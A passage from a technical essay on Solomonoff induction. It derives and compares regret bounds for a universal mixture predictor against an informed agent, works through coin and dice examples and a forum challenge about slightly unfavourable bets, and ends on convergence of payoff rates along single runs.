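The agent can compute the next bit's probability, μ(x1)/μ(x), to any precision as long as μ(x) isn't zero, and a history with probability zero almost surely never occurs. The payoffs must also be computable. With infinitely many options, there may be no best one, only better and better ones. Hutter suggests taking an option within some small εₜ of the best possible value, where εₜ shrinks faster than 1/t, and expects the total loss to be finite. That condition isn't quite enough, since 1/(t ln t) shrinks faster than 1/t but still has an infinite sum. Choosing εₜ = 2⁻ᵗ works because its sum is finite.

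Computable agents can therefore reach the informed agent's payoff rate in the limit, and no agent can exceed it, so the exact claim leaves out "or above". The remaining question is how far below this rate M's agent stays.

### Scores for stated probabilities

The logarithmic score is the easiest case. By the chain rule, an agent's total score after a string x is the logarithm of the probability it gave to x, so the informed agent has log₂ μ(x) and M has log₂ M(x). The regret is

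log₂ [μ(x)/M(x)] ≤ k,

by dominance. No averaging is involved, so the limit of k bits holds on every string, including strings that the source would hardly ever produce. If the fair coin has complexity 10, the informed agent's score after a million flips is exactly −1,000,000, and M's is at least −1,000,010.

Sterkenburg proves this for any mixture and any predictor in it, whether or not that predictor is the true source, with the negative logarithm of the predictor's weight as the limit. A computable predictor of complexity 30 can therefore get at most 30 bits ahead of M on any string. It can still get ahead, though. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a predictor that is always certain of a 0 loses nothing on a string of 0s, while M always loses something. Ebtekar and colleagues tighten the limit by letting programs consult all the information available before the predictions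 start. They show that a predictor's lead is then at most the further information its program shares with the data.

On average over the source's runs, the logarithmic regret is the relative entropy.

Under the quadratic score, 1 − (b − q)², an agent that states q when the true probability of a 1 is p has an expected score of

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

The informed agent states q = p and loses only the first subtracted term, which comes from the randomness of the bit. Any other agent also loses the squared error. M's expected regret over all rounds is therefore the sum of its expected squared errors, which is at most 0.347k. For a fair coin of complexity 10, this bound is 3.47 points in total, regardless of the number of rounds.

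### Any payoff between 0 and 1

In most games the agent chooses among a few options, and its payoff can drop suddenly when M's probability crosses the threshold between two of them. A small error in probability can then cause a loss much larger than the square of that error, and the regret can grow without limit.

Define the loss in a round as 1 minus the payoff. Let L be the informed agent's expected total loss over n rounds and D the relative entropy over the same rounds. Hutter proves that for any payoffs between 0 and 1,

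Pₙ(μ) − Pₙ(M) ≤ 2D + 2√(LD).

Since D is at most k ln 2 and L is at most n, the regret is at most 1.39k + 1.67√(nk). Dividing by n shows that the difference in payoff rates goes to zero at least as fast as a constant times 1/√n, which proves the claim for every bounded payoff rule. If the payoffs span 5 dollars instead of 1 point, we can divide them by 5, apply the bound, and multiply the result by 5.

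The proof works one round at a time. Given the bits so far, let l be the informed agent's expected loss in the next round, l′ the expected loss of the agent that uses M, and d the relative entropy for the round. Hutter shows that for every positive number A,

l′ ≤ (1 + A) l + (2 + 1/A) d.

So M's agent may lose slightly more than the informed agent when the two sets of probabilities are nearly equal, but a much larger loss requires a large relative entropy. For example, if M gives heads a probability of 0.45 when the coin's true probability of heads is 0.7, the informed agent guesses heads and has an expected loss of 0.3, while M's agent guesses tails and has an expected loss of 0.7. The relative entropy for the round is 0.127, so with A = 1 the right-hand side is 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.127 = 0.98.

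Adding up the rounds and taking expected values turns l into L and d into D. After subtracting L from both sides, the regret is at most

AL + D/A + 2D.

The number A is still free. Setting it to √(D/L) makes each of the first two terms equal to √(LD), which gives the bound.

To prove the inequality for one round, Hutter uses the fact that the option M's agent chose had the smaller expected loss under M's probabilities. He shows that the worst case involves only two possible outcomes, then uses calculus to minimize the right-hand side minus the left. He also states a slightly smaller bound, D + √(4LD + D²), but omits its proof for general payoffs, describing it as very long and partly numerical.

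For forced guesses on bits, Hutter has a much shorter proof of the smaller bound, which goes as follows. Let m be the distance between the true probability of a 1 and 1/2. If the two agents guess differently, M's probability is on the wrong side of 1/2 or exactly on it, so its error is at least m. The worse guess is right with probability 1/2 − m instead of 1/2 + m, so it costs 2m, which is at most twice the error. Over all rounds the expected squares of these costs add up to at most four times the sum of the expected squared errors, or 2D. Let Q be the expected number of rounds in which the guesses differ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the regret R satisfies

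R ≤ √(2QD).

Whenever the guesses differ, exactly one of the two agents is wrong, so Q is at most their combined expected number of wrong guesses, 2L + R. This gives R² ≤ 2D(2L + R), and solving this inequality for R gives R ≤ D + √(4LD + D²).

Neri Merhav and Meir Feder had already published a bound for general payoffs in a survey of 1998:

Pₙ(μ) − Pₙ(M) ≤ √(2nD).

The proof is very short. For any payoffs between 0 and 1, the shortfall in a round is at most twice the error in M's probability, by the argument used above for the agent that calculates with limited precision. Twice the error is at most √(2d). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected sum of these square roots over n rounds is at most √(2nD). This bound is enough to show that the payoff rates converge.

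Hutter's bound is better when the informed agent does well. Its main term is 2√(LD), which is smaller than √(2nD) when L is less than n/2. If the source prints a fixed sequence and a correct guess has no loss, L is zero and the regret never exceeds 2D, while the Merhav–Feder bound keeps growing. When the informed agent does badly, the Merhav–Feder bound is smaller, but Hutter's is at most √2 times as large plus a constant.

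The same inequality shows that the shortfall in a single round tends to zero with probability 1, because the errors do. The choices may still keep changing. On a fair coin, M's probability of heads can cross 1/2 repeatedly, and its guess changes each time, but its expected payoff stays the same.

#### Why the bound uses relative entropy

For forced guesses, the squared errors (added up over both symbols) can replace D in Hutter's bound, but this doesn't work for payoffs in general. Hutter's counterexample can be read as a choice about whether to raise an alarm. A false alarm has a loss of 0.1, missing a real danger has a loss of 1, and the other two outcomes have no loss. Suppose that the danger never occurs but M gives it a probability of 0.1. Under M, the expected loss is 0.1 for staying quiet and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for raising the alarm, so M's agent raises the alarm and loses 0.1, while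 the informed agent loses nothing. The squared errors for the two symbols add up to 0.02, which would give a bound of 0.04 on the regret, less than the actual regret of 0.1. The relative entropy is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, which gives a bound of 0.21.

#### Unbounded payoffs

These proofs use the fact that a wrong choice lowers the payoff by at most 1. Without a limit of this kind, the conclusion can fail. Suppose the coin again lands heads with probability 0.7, and a correct guess in round t has a payoff of 4ᵗ. The first t − 1 flips are all tails with probability 0.3ᵗ⁻¹. For large t, M then gives tails a probability above 1/2, so its agent guesses tails, and its expected payoff in that round is 0.4 × 4ᵗ lower than the informed agent's. These all-tails runs alone contribute 1.6 × 1.2ᵗ⁻¹ to the expected regret in round t. This contribution grows exponentially, so the regret divided by the number of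 rounds doesn't go to zero.

The logarithmic score is also unbounded, but dominance limits its total regret. For any other unbounded rule, the convergence theorem alone doesn't guarantee that large losses have small enough probabilities, so this needs a separate proof.

### A fair coin and a biased coin

The general bounds can be far from the true regret. Suppose that the fair coin has complexity 10 and that the agents make a million forced guesses. D is at most 6.93 and L is 500,000, so Hutter's bound is

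2 × 6.93 + 2√(500,000 × 6.93) ≈ 3,740

lost guesses, or 0.0037 per round. But on a fair coin every guess is right with probability 1/2, whatever M's probabilities are. The true expected regret is zero.

If the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 has complexity 20, Hutter's bound for a million rounds is about 4,110 lost guesses. Counting the rounds in which M's agent makes the worse guess, tails, gives a much smaller bound. The agent guesses tails only when M gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less. M's error is then at least 0.2, so each such round adds at least 0.04 to the sum of the squared errors. The expected sum is at most 0.347 × 20 = 6.93, so the expected number of worse guesses is at most 6.93/0.04, or about 173. Each one reduces the expected number of correct guesses by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the expected regret is at most about 69 guesses for any number of rounds.

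The calculation works for any source whose probability of a 1 always stays at least a fixed distance m, called the margin, from 1/2, even if that probability changes from round to round. The expected regret is then at most (k ln 2)/m for every n. Hutter gives a bound of this kind with m² in place of m, which comes to 347 for the coin above. The improvement comes from accounting for how much expected payoff a worse guess loses, which is little when the margin is small.

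The following table compares the bounds for a million forced guesses. The last row is a source that prints one fixed sequence.

| Source | k | Informed agent's expected wrong guesses | Hutter's bound on the regret | Merhav–Feder bound | Bound from the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin | 10 | 500,000 | 3,740 | 3,720 | none, but the true regret is 0 |
| 0.7 heads | 20 | 300,000 | 4,110 | 5,270 | 69 |
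| 0.99 heads | 20 | 10,000 | 770 | 5,270 | 28 |
| Fixed sequence | 20 | 0 | 28 | 5,270 | 28 |

Under the quadratic score, the general bound is again much looser than the one for a particular case. On the fair coin, the informed agent's expected loss is 1/4 per round. Over a million rounds, Hutter's formula allows a regret of about 2,650 points, while the direct calculation gave 3.47.

### When the regret grows like √n

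Regret is largest for sources whose margin is between that of a fair coin and that of a coin with 0.7 heads. A fair coin has no margin, so either guess has the same expected payoff and regret is zero. Regret also stays bounded for the 0.7 coin, because its large margin makes mistakes rare.

Suppose that the true probability is always at distance m from 1/2. A worse guess costs 2m. M's agent can make at most n of them in n rounds, and it can also expect to make at most D/(2m²) of them, because of the limit on the squared errors. The regret is thus at most 2mn and at most D/m. With a smaller margin the first limit falls and the second rises, and they are equal at

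m = √(D/(2n)),

where both come to √(2nD). This is the Merhav–Feder bound again. For a million rounds with D = 6.93, the worst margin is about 0.0019, which means a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5019. But no single margin stays the worst one. Over a hundred million rounds, the limit of D/m for that coin is still about 3,720, while the Merhav–Feder bound has risen to 37,200. For the regret to keep growing roughly like √n, the source's probabilities have to move closer and closer to the threshold as the rounds go by.

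Hutter shows that no general theorem can give a smaller bound in terms of D and L. Take n = 100 rounds and a list of 2¹⁰⁰ sources, one for each string of 100 bits. In every round a source prints the corresponding bit of its string with probability 0.6 and the opposite bit with probability 0.4. Give all the sources equal weight. Whatever bits have come so far, half of the total weight favours a 1 in the next round and half favours a 0, because the past bits carry no information about the rest of the string. The mixture therefore always predicts 1/2. Suppose that its agent breaks ties by guessing 0 and that the true source favours a 1 in every round. The informed agent expects 40 wrong guesses and the mixture's agent expects 60, so the regret is 20. The squared errors for the two symbols add up to 2, and the smaller form of the bound gives

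2 + √(4 × 40 × 2 + 2²) = 2 + 18 = 20,

which is exact.

The problem arises under any tie-breaking rule. Averaged over all 2¹⁰⁰ sources, every predictor is wrong in half of the rounds. So for each predictor, at least one source on the list leads to 50 or more expected wrong guesses, compared with 40 for the informed agent. The regret is then at least 10, which is half of what the bound allows. Hutter leaves open whether one can close this factor of 2.

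In this example, the bound is exact with squared error as the distance between the mixture and the source, and nearly exact with relative entropy. It is far from exact when stated in terms of the weight. Each source has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so replacing D with 100 ln 2 gives a bound of about 195, which is more than the number of rounds. The example also uses a different list of sources for each n.

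Hutter sketches a second example, with two sources, to deal with the dependence on n. One gives heads a probability of 1/2 + εₜ in round t and the other gives it 1/2 − εₜ, with εₜ proportional to 1/(√t ln t). The example doesn't work as written because his formula makes ε₁ equal to 1/2, so the first flip reveals which source is the true one. Smaller margins fix this. Suppose εₜ is 0.1/(√(t + 1) ln(t + 1)) and the true source, which favours heads, has a starting weight of 0.01. The squares of these margins have a finite sum, so even an endless run of flips provides only limited evidence, here about 0.17 nats on average. Overcoming the starting weights takes ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, so the mixture's agent almost certainly guesses tails for ever and loses 2εₜ in every round. Its regret grows like √n/ln n, reaching about 36 guesses after a million rounds and about 250 after a hundred million.

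In this example, the agent is on the wrong side of the threshold in every round, so it never makes the better choice. Its payoff rate still converges because the difference between the payoffs on the two sides keeps shrinking. Over the first hundred million rounds, the agent loses an average of 0.0000025 guesses per round.

Both examples use specially chosen mixtures. They rule out a stronger theorem for mixtures in general, but they don't show that M itself has regret this large on any computable source.

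#### Other predictors that don't know the source

Hutter proves that no other way of weighting or choosing does better than M everywhere. In each round, the agent that uses a mixture picks the option with the highest average payoff over all the hypotheses, weighted by their credibility. If another agent's expected payoff were at least as high on every hypothesis and higher on one of them, its weighted average would be higher, which contradicts the way the first agent chose. Economists call such a choice Pareto-optimal.

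The property is weak, because every mixture with positive weights has it. It does limit how much an agent can gain by specialising. If an agent's expected payoff is one point lower than M's on a source of weight 2⁻¹⁰ and the same as M's on all but one of the other sources, it can be at most 2²⁰ points higher, or about a million, on that remaining source if its weight is 2⁻³⁰. A programmer who expects a particular complicated source can therefore write an agent that does much better than M on it for a long time and only slightly worse on simple sources. The two agents' payoffs match only in their rate in the limit.

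### How long before the average profit is positive

For games played for money, Hutter turns the bound around and asks how many rounds an agent needs before its expected average profit is positive. Suppose that the informed agent's average profit is p dollars per round, with p above zero, and that the largest and smallest possible profits in a round differ by r dollars. The agent that uses M has a positive expected average profit as soon as

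n > (2r/p)² k ln 2.

His example uses two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with four black and two white. In each round the dealer chooses a die by a fixed rule, such as using the first die whenever the corresponding digit of π is a 7. The player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. Someone who knows the rule bets on the likelier colour and expects a profit of 2/3 × $5 − $3, or about 33 cents, per round. With r = 5 and p = 1/3, the formula gives 900 k ln 2 rounds. A sharper version, which also uses the largest possible profit of $2, gives 330 k ln 2. If the dice and the dealer's rule together have complexity k = 20, these are about 12,500 and 4,600 rounds.

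The margin gives a better figure. The true probability of black is always 1/3 or 2/3, so it is 1/6 away from 1/2. The expected number of bets lost by choosing the wrong colour is at most 6 k ln 2, and each is worth $5, so M's agent falls at most 30 k ln 2 dollars behind the informed agent. At 33 cents a round, the informed agent earns that much in 90 k ln 2 rounds, or about 1,250 rounds for k = 20.

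Hutter explains the square in his formula intuitively. He treats the average profit p as a signal hidden in noise of size r. Finding the sign of such a signal takes about (r/p)² observations, and the agent has about k bits to learn. He calls equating the signal with the average profit the weakest part of the explanation, because he has no argument for it.

Changing the stake suggests that the identification is wrong in this game. If the player stakes $3.30 instead of $3, the informed agent's profit falls by a factor of ten, to 3.3 cents per round. The dice and the dealer's rule don't change, so the source is no harder to learn, and a bet on the wrong colour still costs the same. M's agent still falls at most 30 k ln 2 dollars behind, but the informed agent needs ten times as many rounds, 900 k ln 2, to earn that amount. Hutter's sharper formula rises by a factor of about 92, to 30,300 k ln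 2. For k = 20, the two figures are about 12,500 and 420,000 rounds.

All of these results hold only if the informed agent makes a profit. If the stake is $3.50 and the rules don't allow players to decline the bet, the informed agent loses about 17 cents per round, and the average loss of M's agent approaches the same amount.

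## Testing the guarantee on a bet at slightly bad odds

The payoff claim began as a reply to a challenge in the thread under *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*. A commenter imagined flipping a fair coin forever and offering the predictor the same bet before each flip, in which it would gain 1 point on heads and lose 1.000001 points on tails. The commenter suspected that the predictor would accept infinitely often.

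The informed agent declines every time and earns 0, so the regret of M's agent is its expected loss on the bets it accepts. The suspicion is wrong for this bet, but a similar worry is correct.

### How many bad bets M's agent can accept

If M assigns heads a probability of q, the bet's expected value under M is q − 1.000001(1 − q) points. This is positive when q is above 1.000001/2.000001, or about 0.50000025, so M's agent accepts only when M overestimates the probability of heads by more than about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

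Each acceptance adds more than (2.5 × 10⁻⁷)² = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ to the sum of the squared errors. For a fair coin of complexity 10, the expected sum over all rounds is at most 3.47. The expected number of acceptances is then at most

3.47 / (6.25 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 5.5 × 10¹³.

With probability 1, M's agent therefore accepts only finitely many bets. Each accepted bet wins 1 point half of the time and loses 1.000001 points the other half, an average loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷ points, so the expected total loss is at most about 28 million points. The agent's payoff rate tends to 0, the same rate as an agent that always declines.

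The limit is this high because the odds are nearly fair. The next table repeats the calculation for larger disadvantages, still with k = 10.

| Points lost on tails | Probability of heads needed to accept | Limit on expected acceptances | Limit on expected total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.5238 | 6,110 | 306 |
| 1.001 | 0.50025 | 56 million | 27,800 |
| 1.000001 | 0.50000025 | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 28 million |

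Making the disadvantage ten times smaller makes the limit on acceptances about a hundred times larger, but the average loss per acceptance is only a tenth as large, so the limit on the total loss grows by a factor of ten. At one flip per second, 5.5 × 10¹³ flips would take about 1.8 million years. Until then, the theorem adds nothing to the obvious fact that even an agent that accepts every bet loses only 5 × 10⁻⁷ points per round.

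The figures above are averages over runs. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a bound for a single run: with probability at least 1 − δ, the Hellinger distances over all rounds add up to at most ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ), where w is the true source's starting weight. The squared error in a binary round is never larger than the Hellinger distance, so this also limits the number of acceptances. With w = 2⁻¹⁰ and δ = 0.05, the sum is at most 12.9, and at least 95% of runs have no more than 2.1 × 10¹⁴ acceptances. Dividing the limit on the average by 0.05 gives a looser bound for the same share of runs, 1.1 × 10¹⁵. The gap is wider for rarer runs: for all but one run in a million, the single-run bound is 5.5 × 10¹⁴, while dividing the limit on the average by one millionth gives 5.5 × 10¹⁹.

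Neither bound limits how late the last acceptance can come. One participant in the thread pointed out that M includes programs that relay coin flips for a very large number of rounds and then print only zeros or only ones. Until the switch, such a program predicts exactly as the fair coin does, so the data can't lower its weight relative to the coin's. Suppose it switches to all heads after N flips and its weight is r times the fair coin's. In the next round it raises M's probability of heads by about r/2, unless other hypotheses offset this. That is enough for an acceptance if r is above 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the program can use about 20 extra bits to specify N. A program that short may still compute an enormous number, so M's agent could decline for a very long time and then accept a few more bets just after round N.

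### Squared errors and absolute errors

The challenger then looked up the convergence theorem in Li and Vitányi's textbook and raised a better objection. The proof limits the squared errors but is too weak to limit the absolute errors, because "the derivative of the absolute error jumps discontinuously". The challenger thought this left a way to cheat, since only the absolute error matters for taking bets.

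A limit on the total relative entropy also limits the total squared error, but not the total absolute error. Suppose the coin is fair and M's error is e. For small e, the relative entropy for the round is about 2e². This shrinks faster than |e| as e approaches zero, so no constant multiple of it stays above |e|. An error of 0.1 is about 5 times the relative entropy it produces, and an error of 0.001 is about 500 times.

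The limit on absolute errors is weaker by an amount that depends on the source. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* bounds the expected sum of these errors over n rounds by D + √(2ED), where E is the expected number of mistakes made by an agent that knows the source and samples its guesses from the true probabilities. If the source prints one fixed sequence, E is zero and the absolute errors add up to at most k ln 2. On a fair coin, E is n/2 and the bound grows like √n. Of the paper's upper bounds, only the one on squared errors stays finite when E is infinite.

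Another commenter replied that the absolute error is the square root of the squared error, so if the squared error falls faster than 1/n, the absolute error falls faster than 1/√n. This is true in a single round, and it also works for averages, because the expected absolute error is never larger than the square root of the expected squared error. The premise can fail, though, because the squared errors can exceed 1/n infinitely often. Even when the premise holds, the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a bound of 1/√n per round adds up to about 2√n over n rounds. That allows a total absolute error of about 2,000 in a million rounds, and an infinite total in the long run.

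The challenger then explicitly inferred that the predictor makes infinitely many wrong bets if its expected absolute error falls like 1/n or more slowly. This doesn't follow for a bet at fixed odds, because the agent still declines when the error is below the margin. Errors of exactly 1/n have an infinite sum, but from round 4 million onwards each is too small to make the agent accept.

The squared bound is enough when the disadvantage is fixed, because each wrong bet then adds at least a fixed amount to a sum of squared errors whose expected value is finite. Rare, large errors would lead to infinitely many wrong bets if, for example, independent errors of 1/2 occurred in round n with probability 2/n. The convergence theorem rules this case out for M because the expected squares of these errors have an infinite sum.

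Earlier in the exchange, the challenger had offered to drop the bets and instead count the rounds in which M's probability differs from 0.5 by some epsilon. The limit on the number of large errors applies to that count too, so this alternative leads to the same answer. Nobody in the thread pointed this out, and the discussion ended when one participant objected to talking about bets at all.

### A mixture whose absolute errors have an infinite sum

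The worry about absolute errors is sound for some mixtures. Give weight 1/2 to a fair coin and weight 1/2 to a fading coin, whose probability of heads in round t is

1/2 + 1/(4t).

The fading coin starts at 0.75, falls to 0.625 and then 0.583, and keeps approaching 0.5. The squares of its differences from the fair coin add up to π²/96, or about 0.103, but the first n differences add up to about (ln n)/4, which grows without limit.

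Suppose that the fair coin is the true source. If the first four flips are heads, tails, tails, heads, the mixture predicts heads with probabilities 0.625, 0.575, 0.544 and 0.530, and the fading coin's weight after the fourth flip is 51%. Much of the evidence about which coin is in use comes in these early rounds. In round t, a head multiplies the fading coin's weight relative to the fair coin's by 1 + 1/(2t), and a tail multiplies it by 1 − 1/(2t). The logarithm of the relative weight is therefore a sum of independent terms. Their means add up to ½ ln(2/π), about −0.23, and their variances to about 0.47. Since both totals are finite, the sum converges with probability 1, and the fading coin's weight settles strictly between 0 and 1, so no number of flips will eliminate the wrong hypothesis. The median of the limiting weight is 44%.

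Shizuo Kakutani's theorem of 1948 covers the general case of independent rounds. Two such sources either assign probability zero to the same events, or some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. As long as the probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, the first case holds exactly when the squared differences between the two sources' probabilities in each round have a finite sum. If the fading coin differed from the fair one by 1/(4√t) instead, that sum would be infinite and the fading coin's weight would go to zero.

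*Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2020) shows that one direction also holds without independence. If a sequence passes every computable test of randomness for two computable sources, the squared differences between the sources' predictions along it have a finite sum. The proof uses a third source whose probability in each round is halfway between the other two. If the two sources' predictions differed too much, the third source would give the sequence a far higher probability than they do, and the sequence would fail a test.

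In the mixture of the two coins, the error in round t is the fading coin's current weight divided by 4t. Since that weight tends to a positive limit, the absolute errors sum to infinity with probability 1, but very slowly. With a weight of 44%, their total is about 1.6 after a million rounds and 3.1 after a trillion.

At the challenger's odds, this mixture's agent accepts the bet as long as the weight divided by 4t is above 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a weight of 44%, it accepts in every round up to about round 440,000 and in none after that. The weight can't exceed 1, so the agent always stops accepting by round one million, and its total expected loss from accepting is at most half a point. The squared-error bound for a starting weight of 1/2 allows 5.5 × 10¹² acceptances, over five million times that one-million limit.

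The absolute errors can have an infinite sum even when the wrong hypothesis's weight goes to zero. This happens if the fading coin is replaced with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After a million flips with 500,500 heads, a typical result for a fair coin, this hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.5005 and has a weight of about 0.2%, so the mixture's error is about one in a million. As the number of flips n grows, the hypothesis's weight and its distance from 0.5 both tend to shrink like 1/√n. The error is therefore typically of order 1/n, and the absolute errors again have an infinite sum.

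### Disadvantages that shrink

An agent whose errors keep shrinking can still accept bad bets forever if the odds improve as quickly. In the mixture with the fading coin, suppose the agent loses 1 + 0.1/t points on tails in round t. The margin is then slightly less than 0.1/(4t), and the agent accepts whenever the fading coin's weight is at least 10%. In more than 98% of runs the weight never falls below that, so the agent accepts every bet. The expected loss in round t is 0.05/t, which adds up to 0.72 points after a million rounds and 1.41 points after a trillion. The total after n rounds has no upper limit, but it grows only like ln n, so the loss per round still tends to zero.

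The squared-error theorem limits how slowly the disadvantage can shrink for the agent to keep accepting. Let δₜ be the disadvantage in round t, so that tails cost 1 + δₜ. Accepting requires an error of at least about δₜ/4, so the expected sum of δₜ² over the accepted rounds is at most about 5.5k. If δₜ is 1/√t, M's agent can't accept in every round, or even in every tenth round, because the sum of 1/t over those rounds is infinite. It could still accept in rounds that are further and further apart.

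A participant in the thread conceded that a predictor would accept the bet "now and then" if the disadvantage kept decreasing, but added that adjusting the disadvantage to the predictor's earlier decisions amounts to an environment with hypercomputation, the ability to calculate what no program can. The schedule 0.1/t doesn't require hypercomputation, though tailoring each offer to M does. Suppose a seller knows M's probabilities and, whenever M overestimates heads, sells a ticket that pays 1 point on heads for just under the price M considers fair. When M overestimates tails, the seller offers a ticket on tails instead. M's agent buys every time M is wrong, and its expected loss is almost exactly M's absolute error. The challenger is therefore right that only the absolute error matters in this game.

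No program can act as the seller, since M is uncomputable. But the flips still come from a fair coin, so the convergence theorem still holds. Hutter's bound of √(2nD) on the total absolute error counts the errors for both symbols, so the agent's expected loss is at most half of it, √(nD/2). With k = 10, this is at most 1,862 points over a million rounds, or 0.0019 per round. The bound on the loss per round shrinks like 1/√n, so the payoff rate tends to zero even if the seller knows M's probabilities exactly.

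### Whether M's own absolute errors have an infinite sum

No published result seems to settle whether the absolute errors on a fair coin sum to infinity for every universal mixture. Recent work still measures total error in other ways. For example, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses squared error, Hellinger distance and relative entropy.

The mixture with the fading coin doesn't settle the question, even though M also contains that coin, because M contains infinitely many other hypotheses and their errors may cancel. We can see how complete the cancellation can be by changing the fading coin so that it becomes permanently fair once the probability it has given to the flips so far is at least 4/3 of the fair coin's. One biased round multiplies this ratio by at most 1.5, so the ratio never exceeds 2. In at least 31% of the fair coin's runs, the ratio never reaches 4/3.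 In those runs the bias lasts forever, and the differences from the fair coin have an infinite sum.

A second source, the counterweight, gives each string twice the fair coin's probability minus the modified coin's. This is never negative, and it satisfies all the conditions for a computable source. An equal mixture of the modified coin and its counterweight is exactly the fair coin, so its error is zero in every round. A mixture's differences from the truth can therefore have a finite sum even when it contains a hypothesis whose differences have an infinite sum. In M, how much the differences cancel depends on the weights, which depend on the universal machine.

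The choice of machine can matter for questions like this one. Milovanov describes a universal mixture, constructed by Hutter and Andrej Muchnik, that fails to converge on one sequence that is random for the fair coin. Any infinite run of flips can be read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and this sequence gives the digits of Chaitin's number, which a program can approximate from below but never calculate to a known precision. The mixture puts nearly all its weight on a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over the numbers below Chaitin's number and gives none to those above it. Along this sequence, the hypothesis gives every 0 probability 1, while the fair coin gives it 1/2. A single sequence has probability zero under the fair coin, so this failure does not affect expected errors.

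If the expected absolute errors have a finite sum for some universal machine, an agent that uses M on that machine can lose only a limited expected number of points to the ticket seller. If the sum is infinite, the expected loss grows without limit, but no faster than √n.

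## From expected payoffs to the payoffs of a single run

The regret bounds apply to averages over every sequence the source might produce, but an agent sees only one of them. An average can hide bad runs. If an agent lost 1 point per round in one run out of a thousand and nothing in the others, its average loss would be only 0.001 points per round.

Two agents' total payoffs can differ widely in a single run even when the expected regret is zero. Suppose the agents guess flips of a fair coin, and M's agent guesses the opposite of the informed agent in every round. Both expect to be right half of the time, but after a million rounds one or the other will typically be about 1,000 correct guesses ahead. A guarantee for single runs therefore has to be about the payoff rate, which in this example differs between the agents by at most about 0.002 in 95% of runs.

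Hutter bounded the expected losses and left it to future work to show that the ratio of the two agents' actual losses is close to 1 with high probability. For bounded payoffs, two steps lead from the expected payoffs to the actual ones.

### Expected payoffs along one run

Just before round t of a particular run, the past bits are fixed, the agent has made its choice, and only the next bit is uncertain. The expected payoff at this point is an average over that bit's two possible values, not over whole sequences.

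After any history, the inequality behind the Merhav–Feder bound limits the expected shortfall of M's agent in the next round to √(2d), where d is that round's relative entropy. This limit tends to zero with probability 1. The running average of these expected shortfalls therefore also tends to zero, because a few large ones at the start count for less as the number of rounds grows.

To see how fast this happens on a single run, we can use the bound on the sum of the Hellinger distances that limited the number of bad bets. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* has a short proof of it. Let hₜ be the Hellinger distance in round t, and let Nₜ be the sum, over the two possible bits, of the square root of the true probability times the predicted one. Multiplying out the squares in hₜ shows that

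Nₜ ≤ 1 − hₜ/2 ≤ exp(−hₜ/2).

Now define a third predictor R, which gives each bit the square root of that product, divided by Nₜ so that the two probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying over n rounds and using dominance gives

R(x) ≥ 2^(−k/2) μ(x) exp[(h₁ + … + hₙ)/2].

Over all strings of n bits, the left-hand sides sum to 1, so the average of exp[(h₁ + … + hₙ)/2] over the source's runs is at most 2^(k/2). Because this is the average of an exponential, large values of h₁ + … + hₙ must be very rare, and the earlier bound follows. The factor 1/2 in the exponent is the largest possible for M, because with any larger factor the average can be infinite on some computable source.

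For k = 10, the Hellinger distances add up to less than 20.8 in 99.9% of runs. The squares of M's errors add up to no more than that total, and the shortfall in each round is at most twice M's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shortfalls over a million rounds in those runs add up to at most 2√(1,000,000 × 20.8), or about 9,100 points, which is 0.0091 points per round.

### From expected to actual payoffs

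The second step compares the payoff an agent gets in a round with its expected payoff just before the bit arrived. Suppose an agent guesses heads on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. Its expected payoff is 0.7 points and it gets either 1 or 0, so the difference is +0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3, which averages to zero.

The same is true in every round of any game, whatever has happened before. Probability theorists call such differences martingale differences. Their running total is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The differences don't have to be independent, so the source and the agent's choices may depend on the past in any way.

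The law of large numbers extends to bounded martingale differences, so their average tends to zero with probability 1. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives the rate. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability that the average actual payoff over n rounds differs by g or more from the average of the round-by-round expected payoffs is at most

2 exp(−2ng²).

With a million rounds and a gap of g = 0.005, the bound is 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²². Adding the bounds for this and every later round shows that the chance of a gap this large at any time from the millionth round onwards is below 10⁻¹⁷. Such sums are finite for every positive g, so with probability 1 the gap between the two averages exceeds any given size only finitely often. This proves the form of the law of large numbers needed here.

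Both agents' actual payoff rates approach the averages of their expected payoffs, and those averages approach each other, so the difference between the actual rates tends to zero with probability 1. For k = 10 and a million rounds, M's agent is less than 0.02 points per round behind the informed agent in all but about one run in a thousand. This bound allows 0.0091 for errors in M's probabilities and 0.01 for the two agents' luck. The chance that luck exceeds its allowance is negligible compared with one in a thousand.

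The result also covers a competitor that randomises, if we count its private coin flips as part of the run. Its expected payoff in each round is at most the informed agent's, so with probability 1 its payoff rate can't stay above that of M's agent by any fixed amount. There are only countably many computable agents, and a countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero. So with probability 1, no computable agent has a better payoff rate in the limit.

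This doesn't extend to competitors chosen in hindsight. After a million flips, someone can write a program that contains those flips and guesses every one correctly. This computable agent is half a million guesses ahead of M's agent. But it doesn't contain any later flips, so its average lead per round shrinks to zero as the flips continue.

The ratio that Hutter asked about tends to 1 if the rates converge and the informed agent's average loss stays above some positive level. On the 0.7 coin, for example, both agents' average losses tend to 0.3. If the source becomes increasingly predictable and the informed agent's average loss shrinks to zero, even a tiny difference in rates may be large compared with that loss, so this case needs a finer inequality than Azuma–Hoeffding.

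### The logarithmic score on a single run

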